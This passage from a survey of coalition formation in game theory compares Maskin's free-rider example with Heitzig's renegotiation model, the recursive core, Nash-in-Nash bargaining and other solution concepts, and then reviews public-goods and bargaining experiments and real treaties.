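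This result depends a good deal on the exit rule. When a signatory cancels an agreement that all three players signed at once, all three are on their own again, so nobody can leave Maskin's grand coalition and collect 9 from a remaining pair. Hart and Kurz's γ rule makes the same assumption. Heitzig leaves out the case that Maskin's free-rider depends on, in which one player withdraws and the others continue together. Heitzig defends cancellation by a single party as realistic and cites the withdrawal clause in the Paris Agreement. But when a country uses that clause, the agreement remains in force for everyone else.

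### When the grand coalition forms

In Heitzig's model, players can never settle permanently in a structure with several coalitions, because if they expected to stay in it for ever, they would all gain from one more agreement. When a single player can cancel an agreement, the proof also requires that players are not exactly indifferent between certain outcomes. Players can then fail to come together only by endlessly forming and cancelling smaller agreements, which Heitzig rules out in three cases.

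- **Impatient players:** If the players care little enough about the future and every agreement benefits its signatories, nobody cancels anything. With n players, they reach the grand coalition in at most n − 1 steps.
- **Three players:** The grand coalition forms however patient they are, under either rule for cancelling.
- **Small distributional stakes:** With any number of players, the grand coalition forms if each player prefers every possible version of it to every other structure. Heitzig proves this when cancelling needs everyone's consent. When one signatory can cancel, the proof also has to assume that versions of the grand coalition that the players never reach would last.

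With three players, a pair can either bring in the third player or cancel their agreement. An endless cycle would therefore have to run from three separate players to a pair and back. Whoever cancels the pair must have helped to form it, and that player cannot gain in the long run from both moves.

With four players, two pairs can take turns, which makes a longer cycle possible. Heitzig found one in an earlier version of the model. Players A, B, C and D all have the same bargaining weight, and a payoff one period later is worth half as much. The grand coalition always earns 256, but how the players divide that amount depends on when they sign.

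| Agreements in force | Payoffs of A, B, C, D | Payoffs if all four signed now | What happens instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 112, 128 | 4, 4, 116, 132 | A and B sign |
| {A,B} | 120, 120, 0, 0 | 124, 124, 4, 4 | C and D sign |
| {A,B} and {C,D} | 0, 0, 120, 120 | 4, 4, 124, 124 | A and B cancel |
| {C,D} | 0, 0, −8, 8 | 64, 64, 56, 72 | C and D cancel |

The players earn 180 on average over the cycle, well below 256. Each would be happy with some version of the grand coalition, but all four must sign, and at every stage at least one of them prefers to continue the cycle. If they signed with no agreements in force, for example, A and B would get only 4 each for ever, whereas the cycle is worth 32 to each. At the last stage everyone would gain from signing, but C and D would gain more by cancelling and returning to the start.

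The current version of the model no longer permits this cycle. In the earlier version, players compared a move with the value of their present position and could not formally propose to stay put. Now any player can propose that nothing change. C and D, who earn 112 and 128 when no agreements are in force, want to keep things that way, and in some rounds they now succeed.

Heitzig proves that no cycle can run on a fixed schedule, for any number of players. Over a full cycle, a player's prospects must return to where they started, so at some point they fail to improve. At that point he would rather stay or make some other move, and he has a chance of getting his way. Nobody has constructed or ruled out a cycle in which chance decides the next step.

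It is therefore an open question whether the grand coalition must form with four or more players. Before the revision, Heitzig searched for cycles in two four-player economic models, one with a public good and one with competing firms. The search covered several hundred sets of parameters for each model and found only equilibria that ended in the grand coalition. That is encouraging, but the search used the old rules.

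Patience makes the problem harder, because patient players lose little by waiting for a better division. The least understood case is the one where players are patient, any one signatory can cancel an agreement, and the division is based on current payoffs. Heitzig thinks that this case probably fits carbon markets best, and that faster negotiation, for instance by software, brings players closer to it. He proves that the grand coalition forms within n − 1 steps, under either rule for cancelling, if signatories instead divide their long-run gains and no agreement makes its signatories jointly worse off in the long run.

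### How Maskin and Heitzig can both be right

Maskin's game satisfies the conditions of Heitzig's theorem for three players, since the grand coalition earns 24 and the other structures earn at most 23. Yet Maskin finds that the players stay in two coalitions, while Heitzig proves that they end up in one. The two results concern different contracts. In Maskin's procedure, players who fail to agree never negotiate with each other again. In Heitzig's model they can always resume negotiating, and no player can break up the final agreement and still free-ride on a pair that stays together.

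Even if everyone joins in the end, Maskin's criticism of the standard values still partly holds. All the values in the second section give 7.5, 8 and 8.5 in his game, whatever a free-rider gets. But in the table above, player 1 gets 9⅓ if players 2 and 3 sign before him. To predict the final shares, a theorist still needs to know which smaller coalitions formed along the way.

Which account fits a real negotiation depends partly on how much time and money further talks would take. Once players 2 and 3 have signed, bringing in player 1 adds only 1 to the total payoff. If the fees and time needed for a second round outweigh that gain, the pair and the free-rider will stay as they are. If they are small, the main loss comes from delay. Suppose the payoffs recur every period, δ is 0.9, and the pair lasts ten periods before player 1 joins. By Heitzig's formula, the loss is equivalent to about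 0.65 per period, out of a total payoff of 24.

High costs can also favour a single coalition of all players. *Costly binding agreements* argues that with more than two players, the cost of making agreements can sometimes restore an efficient outcome that costless negotiation would miss. In Maskin's game, for example, if every agreement cost 15 to draw up, no pair would be worth forming, so an outsider would have nothing to free-ride on. All three players could still sign together and share the 9 left after that cost.

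The players must also be able to pay each other enough. An outsider who enjoys a public good without contributing will want compensation for taking on part of the cost. In Maskin's game, player 1 needs more than 9 to join. If a law or a tight budget prevents players 2 and 3 from paying him, he will stay out even though his joining would raise the total. Heitzig acknowledges that players could settle permanently in smaller coalitions if side payments are limited.

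Finally, player 1 must trust that the payments will continue after he has given up his position outside. A court can assure him of this by enforcing the agreement and preventing the others from changing it without his consent. Miller and Watson (2025), in *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, study coalitions whose members keep renegotiating among themselves without the outsiders. Their promises to an outsider last only until the next renegotiation. If they renegotiate in every period, they must reward him with direct payments, because he has no reason to believe a promise about later periods.

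## Cooperative solutions that predict separate coalitions, 2003 to 2026

In the models of bargaining and renegotiation, whether Maskin's players end up in one coalition or two depends on who may propose, who may cancel and what happens after a refusal. Maskin wanted a theory that works from the partition function without these details. Several cooperative theories come close. His own game is a good test for them, and in it they should predict a pair and a free-rider.

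### The recursive core

Chen-Ying Huang and Tomas Sjöström proposed the recursive core in 2003, and Kóczy (2007) gave a closely related version in *A recursive core for partition function form games*. Like the ordinary core, the recursive core consists of outcomes from which no group could do better by leaving. Once a group has left, the remaining players face a smaller game, which the theorist solves by the same rule as the original one instead of assuming a fixed response from those players.

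Huang and Sjöström (2010), in *The Recursive Core for Non-Superadditive Games*, define it step by step.

1. A single player, facing a given arrangement of everyone else, gets his worth in that coalition structure.
2. Suppose the theorist has solved every game with fewer players. If a group T leaves, the remaining players may have several outcomes in their own recursive core. The value V(T) is the least that T gets in any of them.
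3. An outcome of the full game is a coalition structure with a division of each coalition's worth among its members. It belongs to the recursive core if every group T, including the group of all players, gets at least V(T) in total.

The definition doesn't require everyone to join, nor does it require the total to be as large as possible.

In Maskin's game, suppose player 1 leaves the grand coalition. Players 2 and 3 earn 14 together and nothing apart, so they form a pair, and V({1}) is 9. The same holds for the other two players. Each player therefore needs at least 9 to stay, but the grand coalition has only 24 to share, so it fails, as it does under the stay-together expectation. If players 2 and 3 instead start as a pair, they share 14, so one of them, say player 2, gets at most 7. If he leaves, players 1 and 3 will form a pair, and he will get 9. The other two pairs fail for the same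 reason. Three separate players would rather form the grand coalition and share 24. Since no arrangement is stable, the recursive core is empty.

This result is awkward for a theory that allows several coalitions, and it also arises with other numbers. Huang and Sjöström prove that if any two coalitions always earn strictly more by merging, a non-empty recursive core can contain only the grand coalition. Maskin's game meets this condition. The recursive core predicts that everyone joins if the free-rider payoff is at most 8, and makes no prediction if the payoff is higher.

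Equilibrium binding agreements do predict a pair and a free-rider here, because coalitions cannot regroup and a player who leaves his partner gets nothing. In every pair, at least one member would like to trade places with the free-rider, so a theory in which the pair lasts has to explain why that member doesn't try to. This question doesn't arise in Maskin's procedure, because contracts are irrevocable.

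### Governments that cost their members something

The recursive core is more useful when merging can leave players worse off. Huang and Sjöström illustrate this with three political parties, Left, Middle and Right, any two of which can form a government. A party may lose supporters by working with an opponent, and in a financial crisis every governing party shares the blame for spending cuts. The following illustrative numbers have the same pattern as one of their examples. If no government forms, a caretaker takes over and every party gets 0.

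| Government | Its members earn in total | The party outside gets |
|---|---|---|
| Left and Right | 10 | −6 |
| Middle and Right | −2 | 8 |
| Left and Middle | −8 | 30 |
| All three | −10 | – |

The recursive core contains two governments. One is Left and Right, the only government that earns anything for its members as a group. The other is Middle and Right, with payoffs of, for example, −5 for Middle and 3 for Right. Middle stays because if it left, Left and Right would govern together and Middle would lose 6. Right stays because Left already gets 8 outside the government and would demand as much to join Right, so Right could keep only 2 of the 10 they would earn together.

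A government of Left and Middle would produce the largest total, 22, because Right gains so much from leaving the crisis to others. But Left and Middle cannot share −8 in a way that keeps both in government, because Left can get 0 by walking out and Middle would lose at most 6 by doing the same.

The government of Middle and Right depends on coalitions being able to regroup. If they could only split, Middle could leave without fearing a government of Left and Right. Allowing regrouping is an advantage over equilibrium binding agreements. But the separate coalitions here arise because working together has drawbacks, one of the reasons Aumann and Dreze had already given, not because of free-riding as in Maskin's example.

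### When the remaining players have no stable outcome

The recursive calculation can also break down partway. *Stationary consistent equilibrium coalition structures constitute the recursive core* (Kóczy, 2015) gives an example in which four players earn 8 together, three earn 5, any pair earns 4 and a player alone earns 1. If player 1 leaves, each pair among the other three can demand 4. Satisfying all three pairs would take 6 in total, but the three players have only 5, so their smaller game has an empty core.

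Under Huang and Sjöström's definition, player 1's value then doesn't exist, and neither does the recursive core of the full game. Yet player 1 would get 1 by leaving, whatever the others do, so he has no reason to give up an equal share of 2. In Kóczy's version, a departure counts as profitable only if the group gains from every outcome in the others' core or, when that core is empty, from everything the others might do. The equal split is then in the core, and so are two separate pairs with 2 for each player, since the pairs also earn 8 in total.

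The difference affects whether each version meets Maskin's wish that a new theory agree with a classical one when there are no externalities. In that case, Kóczy's version becomes the ordinary core, but Huang and Sjöström's does so only if every smaller group of players has a non-empty core of its own.

Others have tried to avoid empty cores by making departures risky. Huang and Sjöström describe a theory by Charles Zheng in which players outside a planned coalition may learn of it and act before it forms. In a game where each player either pollutes or does not, Zheng's version of the core is never empty, and its outcomes are efficient.

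### Bargaining games that lead to the recursive core

Both versions have an underlying bargaining game. Huang and Sjöström's game adapts one by Roberto Serrano and Rajiv Vohra. All players simultaneously propose a coalition structure, the shares within each coalition and an order of the players. If they disagree about the structure or the shares, the game ends and all but one get nothing. If they agree, a rule combines the proposed orders into one. The first player in the combined order may accept the plan or invite a group to leave with him. If the group leaves, the others play the same game among themselves.

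Any player can put himself first by changing the order he proposes, so no one has a fixed advantage. The equilibria lead to exactly the outcomes in the recursive core, even when players can react to the whole history of the talks. The recursive core therefore depends less on the protocol than the models of the 1990s did, where changing the next proposer could change the coalitions. Because the match is exact, there is no equilibrium in pure strategies in Maskin's game, where the recursive core is empty.

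Kóczy's game is closer to Bloch's, except that players also bargain over shares. Kóczy wants players to act only on the current situation, and a six-player example shows why this is hard. The grand coalition earns 12, or 2 each. Suppose player 1 has left alone and players 2 and 3 have left as a pair. Players 4, 5 and 6 can earn 3 in several ways, so they have no preference between these:

| What players 4, 5 and 6 do | Player 1 gets | Players 2 and 3 get in total |
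|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 form a pair, 6 stays alone | 3 | 2 |
| 5 and 6 form a pair, 4 stays alone | 0 | 6 |

To keep the grand coalition together, they must choose the first response if the pair left last and the second if player 1 did. But players who see only the current situation don't know who left last. Kóczy assumes that they make up a history that could have led to it and act on that history, while players considering a departure expect the history least favourable to them. The equilibria then match the recursive core even when some smaller games have no stable outcome. The proof relies on this assumption, but real negotiators seem unlikely to behave this way.

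### Nash bargaining inside coalitions

Vohra and Ray produce definite payoffs by giving every coalition a sharing rule based on the product of gains described earlier. The rule extends John Nash's 1950 solution for two bargainers, under which they split money equally if both would get nothing without an agreement.

In a larger coalition, groups of members may threaten to leave together. Vohra and Ray let the coalition choose the division x that maximises

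∏ (xᵢ − dᵢ)^γᵢ

among the divisions that no group blocks. Here dᵢ is what player i gets without an agreement, and γᵢ is his bargaining weight. A group blocks a division if all its members would get strictly more by carrying out their threat. What a single player gets without an agreement is subtracted from his payoff, so it always affects the result. A group's threat has no effect unless it rules out the division that the coalition would otherwise choose.

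They derive this formula from Nash's conditions and one new condition, which applies when two possible divisions are both solutions. It must be possible to scale up each player's payoffs, by the same factor in both divisions, so that the first division remains a solution while the groups' threats stay the same. They consider this condition natural and weak, but other formulas are possible without it.

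A group may threaten only with the division it would choose for itself. Suppose three players earn 1 together, any pair earns 0.8 and a player alone earns nothing. The core is empty, because the grand coalition would need 1.2 to give every pair at least 0.8. But a pair on its own would split its 0.8 evenly, so the division (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) is stable under this rule. Every pair contains someone who already gets 0.4 and would gain nothing by leaving.

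This is also the theory's least convincing feature. Player 3, who gets 0.2, would offer player 1 slightly more than half of the 0.8 to leave with him, and both would gain. The theory excludes the offer because the pair would not divide its money that way.

### How the threats are found

The theory is called "Nash-in-Nash" because members of a coalition share by Nash's bargaining rule, and the coalitions play a Nash equilibrium against one another. Vohra and Ray calculate the threats from the smallest coalitions upwards, as in their theory of equilibrium binding agreements. A structure is viable, meaning it can last, if each of its coalitions has a division that no group blocks. The structure with everyone alone is viable, and in a structure with one pair, either partner can threaten to return to it. In a coarser structure, a group's threat depends on what happens after it leaves its coalition.

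1. The members left behind become one coalition and all other coalitions stay as they are. If this new structure is viable, the group's threat is what it would get there.
2. If the new structure is not viable, the group expects further splits, ending in one of the coarsest viable structures that they can reach.

The theory predicts the coarsest viable structures, because Vohra and Ray imagine talks that start with everyone and break down as little as possible.

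In Maskin's game, each pair is viable, so the grand coalition is not, and the theory predicts a pair and a free-rider. The pair splits its earnings evenly, which gives the same payoffs as de Clippel and Serrano's model, such as (9, 7, 7) when player 1 stays out. Unlike their model, the theory doesn't require an order of announcements, but it doesn't predict which player stays out.

### Pollution, research and cartels

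In Vohra and Ray's first application, three countries reduce pollution. If country i contributes zᵢ, every country gains z₁ + z₂ + z₃, and country i pays zᵢ³/3 when all countries are alike. A country on its own contributes 1, each member of a pair contributes √2, and each member of the grand coalition contributes √3.

| Coalition structure | Each member of the largest coalition gets | The outsider gets | Total |
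|---|---|---|---|
| All apart | 2.67 | – | 8.00 |
| A pair and an outsider | 2.89 | 3.50 | 9.27 |
| All together | 3.46 | – | 10.39 |

The pair is viable because its members would get less if they separated. Each of the three countries could get 3.50 by staying out. These payoffs add up to 10.49, about 0.1 more than the grand coalition gets. Differences in the countries' size or technology don't change the result, because both totals grow in the same proportion.

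In a research race, three identical firms compete for a prize worth 1, and partners do better research together. When the benefits of teamwork are strong and the firms are very patient, the model's formulas give each firm about 0.22 if all three work separately. A pair earns 0.72 and leaves the outsider with 0.12, while a venture of all three earns almost 1. If the venture split this equally, each firm would get about a third, and any two would prefer to leave for 0.36 each. The venture survives by paying two firms 0.36 each and the third 0.28. The identical firms get different payoffs because every pair must include at least one firm with no reason to leave.

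In the cartel market with three identical firms, the full cartel holds, as it did under equilibrium binding agreements. It may not hold when the firms' costs differ. If the price is 10 minus total output and the unit costs are 2, 3 and 4, every pair would now stay together after a departure, so the firms would earn 9, 4 and 1.78 respectively by leaving alone. The full cartel still holds in this case, because it earns 16, which it divides as (9, 4, 3) with equal bargaining weights. If the price is instead 23 minus total output and the costs are 1, 3 and 5, the firms would earn 64, 36 and 21.78 by leaving alone. These add up to 121.78, more than the 121 that the full cartel earns, so one firm stays out.

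Vohra and Ray conclude that an inefficient outcome can arise when the inefficiency isn't too great. With three players, nobody leaves if a departure would end all cooperation, but leaving becomes worthwhile if the other two keep cooperating and so limit the damage.

They prove that the grand coalition is always viable if there are no externalities, it earns at least as much as any two separate coalitions together, and each player's bargaining weight is the same in every coalition. Efficiency is then a conclusion of the theory. In the running example without free-riding, everyone gets 8, a division that is in the core but is not the Shapley value. With equal weights, the solution is always one of the divisions that Bhaskar Dutta and Debraj Ray proposed in 1989, which are as equal as the groups' threats allow.

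Whether the grand coalition forms can depend on the sharing rule. In de Clippel and Serrano's example with pairs worth 16, 14 and 12 and a grand coalition worth 18, the Shapley value leads players 1 and 2 to exclude player 3. Under Vohra and Ray's rule everyone joins, with payoffs of (8, 6, 4) or (8, 4, 6), because player 1 gets 8 either way and so has no reason to leave with player 2.

### Where a partition function can come from

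Vohra and Ray start with players' strategies, while Maskin gives only a list of worths, which leaves open whether any real choices would produce his numbers. Chan shows that a large class of partition functions can arise from such choices. If any two coalitions always earn strictly more by merging, some ordinary game of strategy produces exactly the given partition function. For each coalition structure, the members of a coalition choose their strategies jointly, and the Nash equilibrium between coalitions gives each one its stated worth.

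In the proof, every player names a coalition that he belongs to. Call a player matched if all members of the coalition he names have also named it, and let k of the n players be matched. The payoffs depend on k and on a positive number θ:

- If everyone is matched, each coalition gets its worth in the resulting structure and divides it equally.
- If some players are unmatched, each of them loses nθ. Each matched player gets θ(n − k) plus the number of members in his coalition.

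When θ is large enough, every coalition does best by having its members name it, whatever the others do. Take two players who earn nothing apart and 10 together, with θ = 5:

| | Player 2 names himself | Player 2 names the pair |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 names himself** | 0, 0 | 6, −10 |
| **Player 1 names the pair** | −10, 6 | 5, 5 |

The players get 10 if they have a contract and choose together, but nothing without one, because each then names only himself. In Maskin's game, each player can name one of four coalitions, and θ = 7 is large enough to produce all of Maskin's numbers.

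The penalties are artificial, so the theorem doesn't show that such situations are common, but it does show that Maskin's numbers are consistent with ordinary strategic behaviour. It also lets theorists apply theories that start with strategies to games for which they have only the partition function. Chan deliberately leaves open which solution to use once the worths are known.

Chan also shows that whether an industry has externalities can depend on how its firms compete. In the earlier example of three firms with costs of 2, 3 and 4, a merger always helps outsiders when firms choose quantities. If they compete on price instead, only the coalition with the lowest cost sells anything, at a price equal to the lowest cost among its rivals. Firm 1's coalition then earns 7 if firm 1 is alone or with firm 3, 12 if it is with firm 2, and 16 if it is with both, however the outsiders organise themselves.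 Coalitions without firm 1 earn nothing. The Shapley value is about (10.83, 3.83, 1.33) and lies in the core, so the problem Maskin raised doesn't arise.

### Choosing a whole coalition structure

Levando (2016), in *Formation of coalition structures as a non-cooperative game 1*, replaces the cooperative solution with a non-cooperative game in which all players simultaneously choose a coalition structure and an action within it. Their choices may conflict, so an outside mechanism turns them into a single structure.

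An example with four colleagues at dinner shows why players choose a whole structure instead of only their own coalition. President A and senior vice-president B want to sit together, and they want the two other vice-presidents at separate tables so that those two can't exchange rumours. A table forms only if everyone at it has agreed.

| Seating | A | B | C₁ | C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, the others alone | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
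| A with B, C₁ with C₂ | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

C₁ and C₂ would each rather sit with A, but A won't agree, so they sit with each other. A and B each lose 2 as a result and cannot prevent it. This is a case of two coalitions with a negative externality. Levando calls the equilibrium unique, but all four choosing to eat alone is also an equilibrium, because nobody can form a shared table without the others' agreement.

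The later version, *Formation of coalition structures as a non-cooperative game*, proves that an equilibrium always exists if players may randomise. That is an advantage over the recursive core, but the equilibria may not narrow down the outcome. Suppose Maskin's players share equally in every coalition and a coalition needs unanimous agreement. The grand coalition, any pair with the third player free-riding, and all three players apart are then all equilibria. If the mechanism instead keeps the remaining players together when one withdraws, the grand coalition is no longer an equilibrium. The mechanism therefore serves the same purpose as the fixed expectations of Hart and Kurz, and the theorist has to specify it.

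The players also never make binding agreements to act jointly. The later version includes a prisoner's dilemma in which two players would each get 0 if they held back, but each gains by not doing so. In equilibrium both get −2, even when they belong to the same coalition, whereas a binding agreement would give them 0. Levando uses the example to separate cooperation from membership in a group, which is a fair point, but these groups are not coalitions in the sense that Maskin's problem requires.

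### Values that follow the formation of coalitions

Grabisch and Funaki (2012), in *A coalition formation value for games in partition function form*, return to a formula for every player's payoff. They define a process as a series of coalition structures through which separate players gradually merge, and a scenario as one growing sequence of coalitions within that process. They measure what players contribute along each scenario and average the contributions over all scenarios. The formula can reproduce the Shapley value and de Clippel and Serrano's externality-free value.

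Other coalitions may merge during the process, so the formula accounts for more than one kind of outsider behaviour. But every process ends with everyone together, and Grabisch and Funaki assume that the grand coalition produces the largest total and ask how to divide that total. Like the earlier values, theirs always divides the full 24 in Maskin's game, and the way coalitions form affects the shares but not who joins.

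In *Values for Markovian Coalition Processes*, Faigle and Grabisch let players enter or leave a coalition at any time, and the process need not end in the grand coalition. Their value measures what players contribute along the way, including when they form separate coalitions. It cannot explain why players form those coalitions, because the theorist specifies the probability of each move.

### Comparison with Maskin's demands

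Chan's theorem allows for externalities and several coalitions but does not choose an outcome. The other theories compare as follows:

| | Recursive core | Nash-in-Nash | Levando's game | Coalition formation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction in Maskin's game | None | A pair and a free-rider | Any structure, if coalitions need unanimity | A division of 24 |
| Several coalitions | Not if merging always raises joint worth | Yes | Yes | Only along the way |
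| Efficiency | Not assumed | Not assumed | Not assumed | Assumed |
| What the theorist must add | Nothing | A sharing rule and a ban on regrouping | A mechanism for settling conflicts | Weights on the ways to merge |
| Result without externalities | The core, in Kóczy's version | A division as equal as threats allow | No general link | The Shapley value is obtainable |

Nash-in-Nash comes closest to answering Maskin's critique. It gives the answer he wanted in his own example, with payoffs and without a fixed order of proposals. Its weakness is that it doesn't allow players who have left to join others. Under the recursive core, which does allow this, the prediction disappears. It is also unclear whether Maskin would accept equal sharing as the classical benchmark, since he had shown that his own procedure leads to the Shapley value.

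The 2025 and 2026 work on expectations doesn't remove this difficulty, because Bonifacio et al. and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos both start from assumed expectations about the outsiders. Heitzig does allow players to regroup, but the result depends on who may cancel an agreement.

Vohra and Ray see two ways to let players from different coalitions join up. One is to determine all the threats together instead of working upwards from small coalitions. The other is to bar any structure from forming twice in the same chain of moves. In Maskin's game, player 2 could leave player 3 to become the free-rider. Player 1, now paired with player 3, could then want to leave as well, but the rule would stop him because his leaving would bring back the original pair. Player 2 would then keep his 9 unless player 3 left instead.

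## Coalitions in experiments and in real agreements

Theorists have to assume or derive what the other players will do when one leaves a coalition, but experimenters can observe it. Researchers can also check Maskin's premise that we usually see several smaller coalitions against laboratory results and the membership of real agreements.

### Three willing members and one outsider

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, gave each player 20 points to keep or contribute to a public good. Each point contributed earned every player 0.4 points in one version of the game and 0.65 in the other. Before contributing, the players could set up an organisation. Each player said whether they were willing to join, the willing players learned how many of them there were, and the organisation formed only if all of them then voted for it. Members had to contribute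 all 20 points and share a cost of 2 points, while outsiders could contribute as much or as little as they liked. In each version, 44 people played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four.

If outsiders contribute nothing, the payoffs are as follows:

| Members | Each member, each outsider (0.4 version) | Each member, each outsider (0.65 version) |
|---|---|---|
| None | everyone gets 20 | everyone gets 20 |
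| 2 | 15, 36 | 25, 46 |
| 3 | 23.33, 44 | 38.33, 59 |
| 4 | 31.5, – | 51.5, – |

The smallest organisation that benefits its members has three members in the first version and two in the second. Kosfeld and colleagues predict exactly these sizes for players who care only about their own points. The reasoning, as in the theory of small stable treaties, is that a member of any larger organisation could drop out and the rest would carry on. Larger organisations are also possible in equilibrium, but only if the players would refuse to form smaller ones.

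| Outcome | 0.4 version, 220 rounds | 0.65 version, 220 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No organisation | 125 | 88 |
| One or two members | 1 | 20 |
| Three members | 15 | 22 |
| All four | 79 | 90 |

Everyone joined in 83 per cent of the organisations that formed in the first version and 68 per cent in the second. These organisations made up only 36 and 41 per cent of all rounds, respectively, because many groups formed no organisation. Groups formed organisations more often with practice, and the whole increase came from organisations of four.

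Refusals explain most of the gap between prediction and outcome. When exactly three players were willing to join, they went ahead only 23 per cent of the time in the first version and 37 per cent in the second. Let p be the probability that the three go ahead, and suppose that nobody contributes without an organisation. In the first version, a player who stays out while the others are willing expects

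44p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 24p.

He would get 31.5 if everyone joined, so staying out is better for him only if p is above 0.48. In the second version, the threshold is 0.81. The actual rates were well below both thresholds, so a player who stayed out expecting the others to stay together would usually have lost points. De Clippel and Serrano said the others' threat to split up was not credible, but these players carried it out. By refusing, each member of a willing trio gave up 3.33 points in the first version and 18.33 in the second.

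Kosfeld and colleagues explain the refusals by a dislike of unequal payoffs. In both versions, the outsider ends up 20.67 points ahead of each member of a trio. In the first version, a player will refuse if each point of that lead bothers him at least as much as losing 0.16 points of his own. In the second version, where a trio earns much more, each point would have to bother him at least as much as losing 0.89 points. This fits the higher rate of acceptance in the second version.

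But selfish players might also refuse a small organisation, because the same four people met 20 times. Three players who turn one down may persuade the fourth to join later. The rise in four-player organisations over time fits both explanations.

Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, found that inequality between members and outsiders can also weaken a coalition by making members less willing to contribute. Few players joined when the rules made members contribute the amount that was best for the coalition as a whole. Requiring smaller contributions did not attract more members, although theory predicted it would. A rule that let each member propose a minimum contribution and made the lowest proposal binding on all members worked better. When the rules forced every player to take part in this process, groups often came close to the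 efficient amount.

In their later article, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2014) describe a trade-off between how many players join and how much they commit to. They conclude that voluntary coalitions achieve less than compulsory ones, which confirms the theory's pessimistic predictions. The two sets of results are compatible because Kosfeld's players could veto an organisation after learning that someone had stayed out, which gave the outsider a reason to join. Members who merely contribute less do not put the same pressure on an outsider.

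Some treaties contain a formal version of that veto. The 1992 convention on the marine environment of the North-East Atlantic could not take effect until every party to the two conventions it replaced had ratified it. In laboratory experiments, groups have provided significantly more of a public good when a coalition could form only if everyone joined.

People also differ in how much they care about others, which gives them another reason to form separate groups. Upadhyay (2025) reports an experiment in which players differed in how much weight they gave to their own payoff and to that of the worst-off player. When players could form coalitions before contributing, they sorted themselves by these preferences, and contributions rose.

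### Seven players who propose in turn

Members of the organisations in these experiments could only join or stay out, so a second coalition never had a chance to form. Sol, Thoron and Willinger (2006), in *Do binding agreements solve the social dilemma?*, tested a game in which it did. They used the bargaining model of Ray and Vohra, with seven players who reduce pollution. Partners share equally, cannot pay outsiders and sign irrevocable agreements. In a coalition with s members, each player gets

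(the sum of the squares of all coalition sizes) − s²/2.

If all seven sign together, each gets 49 − 24.5 = 24.5. A player who stays alone would get 36.5 if the other six formed one coalition. But the next player would then stay alone too, leaving a coalition of five and giving the first player 26.5. The first player does better by forming a pair, because the other five then sign together and each member of the pair gets 27. The theory therefore predicts a pair and a coalition of five, with each member of the five getting 16.5.

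The experiment had two versions. In one, players invited to join a coalition could refuse, as in Ray and Vohra's game. In the other, they had to accept. The theoretical prediction is the same for both.

| Outcome | Players could refuse | Players had to accept |
|---|---|---|
| All seven together | 32 | 53 |
| One coalition, everyone else alone | 48 | 35 |
| Two or more coalitions with at least two members each | 22 | 27 |
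| Everyone alone | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 112 | 115 |

The predicted split into a pair and a coalition of five never appeared when players could refuse, and appeared only 11 times when they could not. Still, Ray and Vohra were right that players would often fail to unite even though everyone could sign one binding agreement. When players could refuse, the seven players earned an average total of 108, compared with 137 in the predicted outcome and 171.5 in the grand coalition.

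Most players simplified the game. Whatever coalitions had already formed, at least 70 per cent of proposals were either for all the remaining players to sign together or for the proposer to stay alone. Very few players tried to free-ride as a pair, which requires working out what the other five will do. When players could refuse, 57 per cent of opening proposals were for all seven to sign together, but someone usually refused, and that player often then stayed alone.

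Sol and colleagues suggest that players made offers to everyone to signal that they wanted to cooperate. A proposer risks little by making such an offer, since they can still stay alone if it fails. Groups that kept the same members between rounds refused such offers less often than groups whose members changed, and the grand coalition became more common towards the end of the sessions.

These results support only part of Maskin's premise. Separate coalitions were common, but the players usually formed one coalition that left some players out, as in his own example. Two or more coalitions with at least two members each appeared in about a fifth of the outcomes.

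### Pairs that leave someone with nothing

Without externalities, Maskin's 2003 theorem implies that all three players will join. Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2021), in *Equal division among the few*, observed the opposite. In their game, three players earn 300 together, any pair earns 260 and a player alone earns nothing. A randomly chosen player proposes a coalition and a division, and after a refusal another player makes a proposal. Real people are unlikely to accept the outcome of Maskin's procedure, in which the first player to arrive would sign up the other two for nothing because they know that competing for the last arrival would cost them the whole 260.

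In this experiment, 108 people played 20 rounds with changing partners. More than 86 per cent of the 720 outcomes were pairs, and equal splits were the most common division. An equal split gives each person 130 in a pair but only 100 in a group of three. The core is also empty, because satisfying every pair would take 390 and all three together get only 300.

Funaki and colleagues added 100 to every player's payoff in every outcome for half the groups. In theory this should make no difference, but the share of pairs rose from 78 to 95 per cent. They suggest that people felt less guilty about excluding someone who would still get 100. But guilt had a limited effect even when the outsider got nothing. In that version, coalitions of three outnumbered pairs in the first round, but pairs were ahead in the second.

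Players in Kosfeld's experiment often refused to let an outsider do better than they did, while most players in this experiment accepted that an outsider would do worse. This kind of concern for fairness helps the grand coalition where Maskin expected it to fail, but does little for it where he expected it to form.

Funaki's game has an empty core, which could by itself explain why the players didn't unite. Shinoda and Funaki (2025), in *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*, compared games with and without a core. They had 360 students bargain in groups of three for up to five minutes. Any player could make an offer at any time, and all three could see it. In every game, three players together earned 120 and a player alone earned nothing, but a pair's earnings varied from game to game. Each game had 120 groups.

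| Pairs AB, AC and BC earn | Core | Groups in which everyone joined |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 100, 90 | empty | 19 |
| 120, 100, 70 | empty | 12 |
| 120, 100, 50 | empty | 11 |
| 120, 100, 30 | empty | 14 |
| 100, 90, 70 | empty | 26 |
| 100, 90, 50 | one division | 31 |
| 100, 90, 30 | many divisions | 31 |
| 90, 70, 50 | many divisions | 63 |
| 90, 70, 30 | many divisions | 51 |
| 70, 50, 30 | many divisions | 109 |

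The grand coalition formed in 82 of 600 groups when the core was empty and in 285 of 600 when it was not. A nonempty core clearly helps, but more than half the groups that had one still left at least 20 of the 120 unclaimed. In the first four games, the players had less reason to form the grand coalition because A and B could earn the full 120 without C.

The jump in the last row occurs because the last game is the only one in which an equal split of the 120, which gives everyone 40, is more than half of what the best pair earns. In every other game, A and B can get at least 45 each by splitting their earnings evenly. When the students formed the grand coalition, they divided the 120 equally in 148 of 367 cases.

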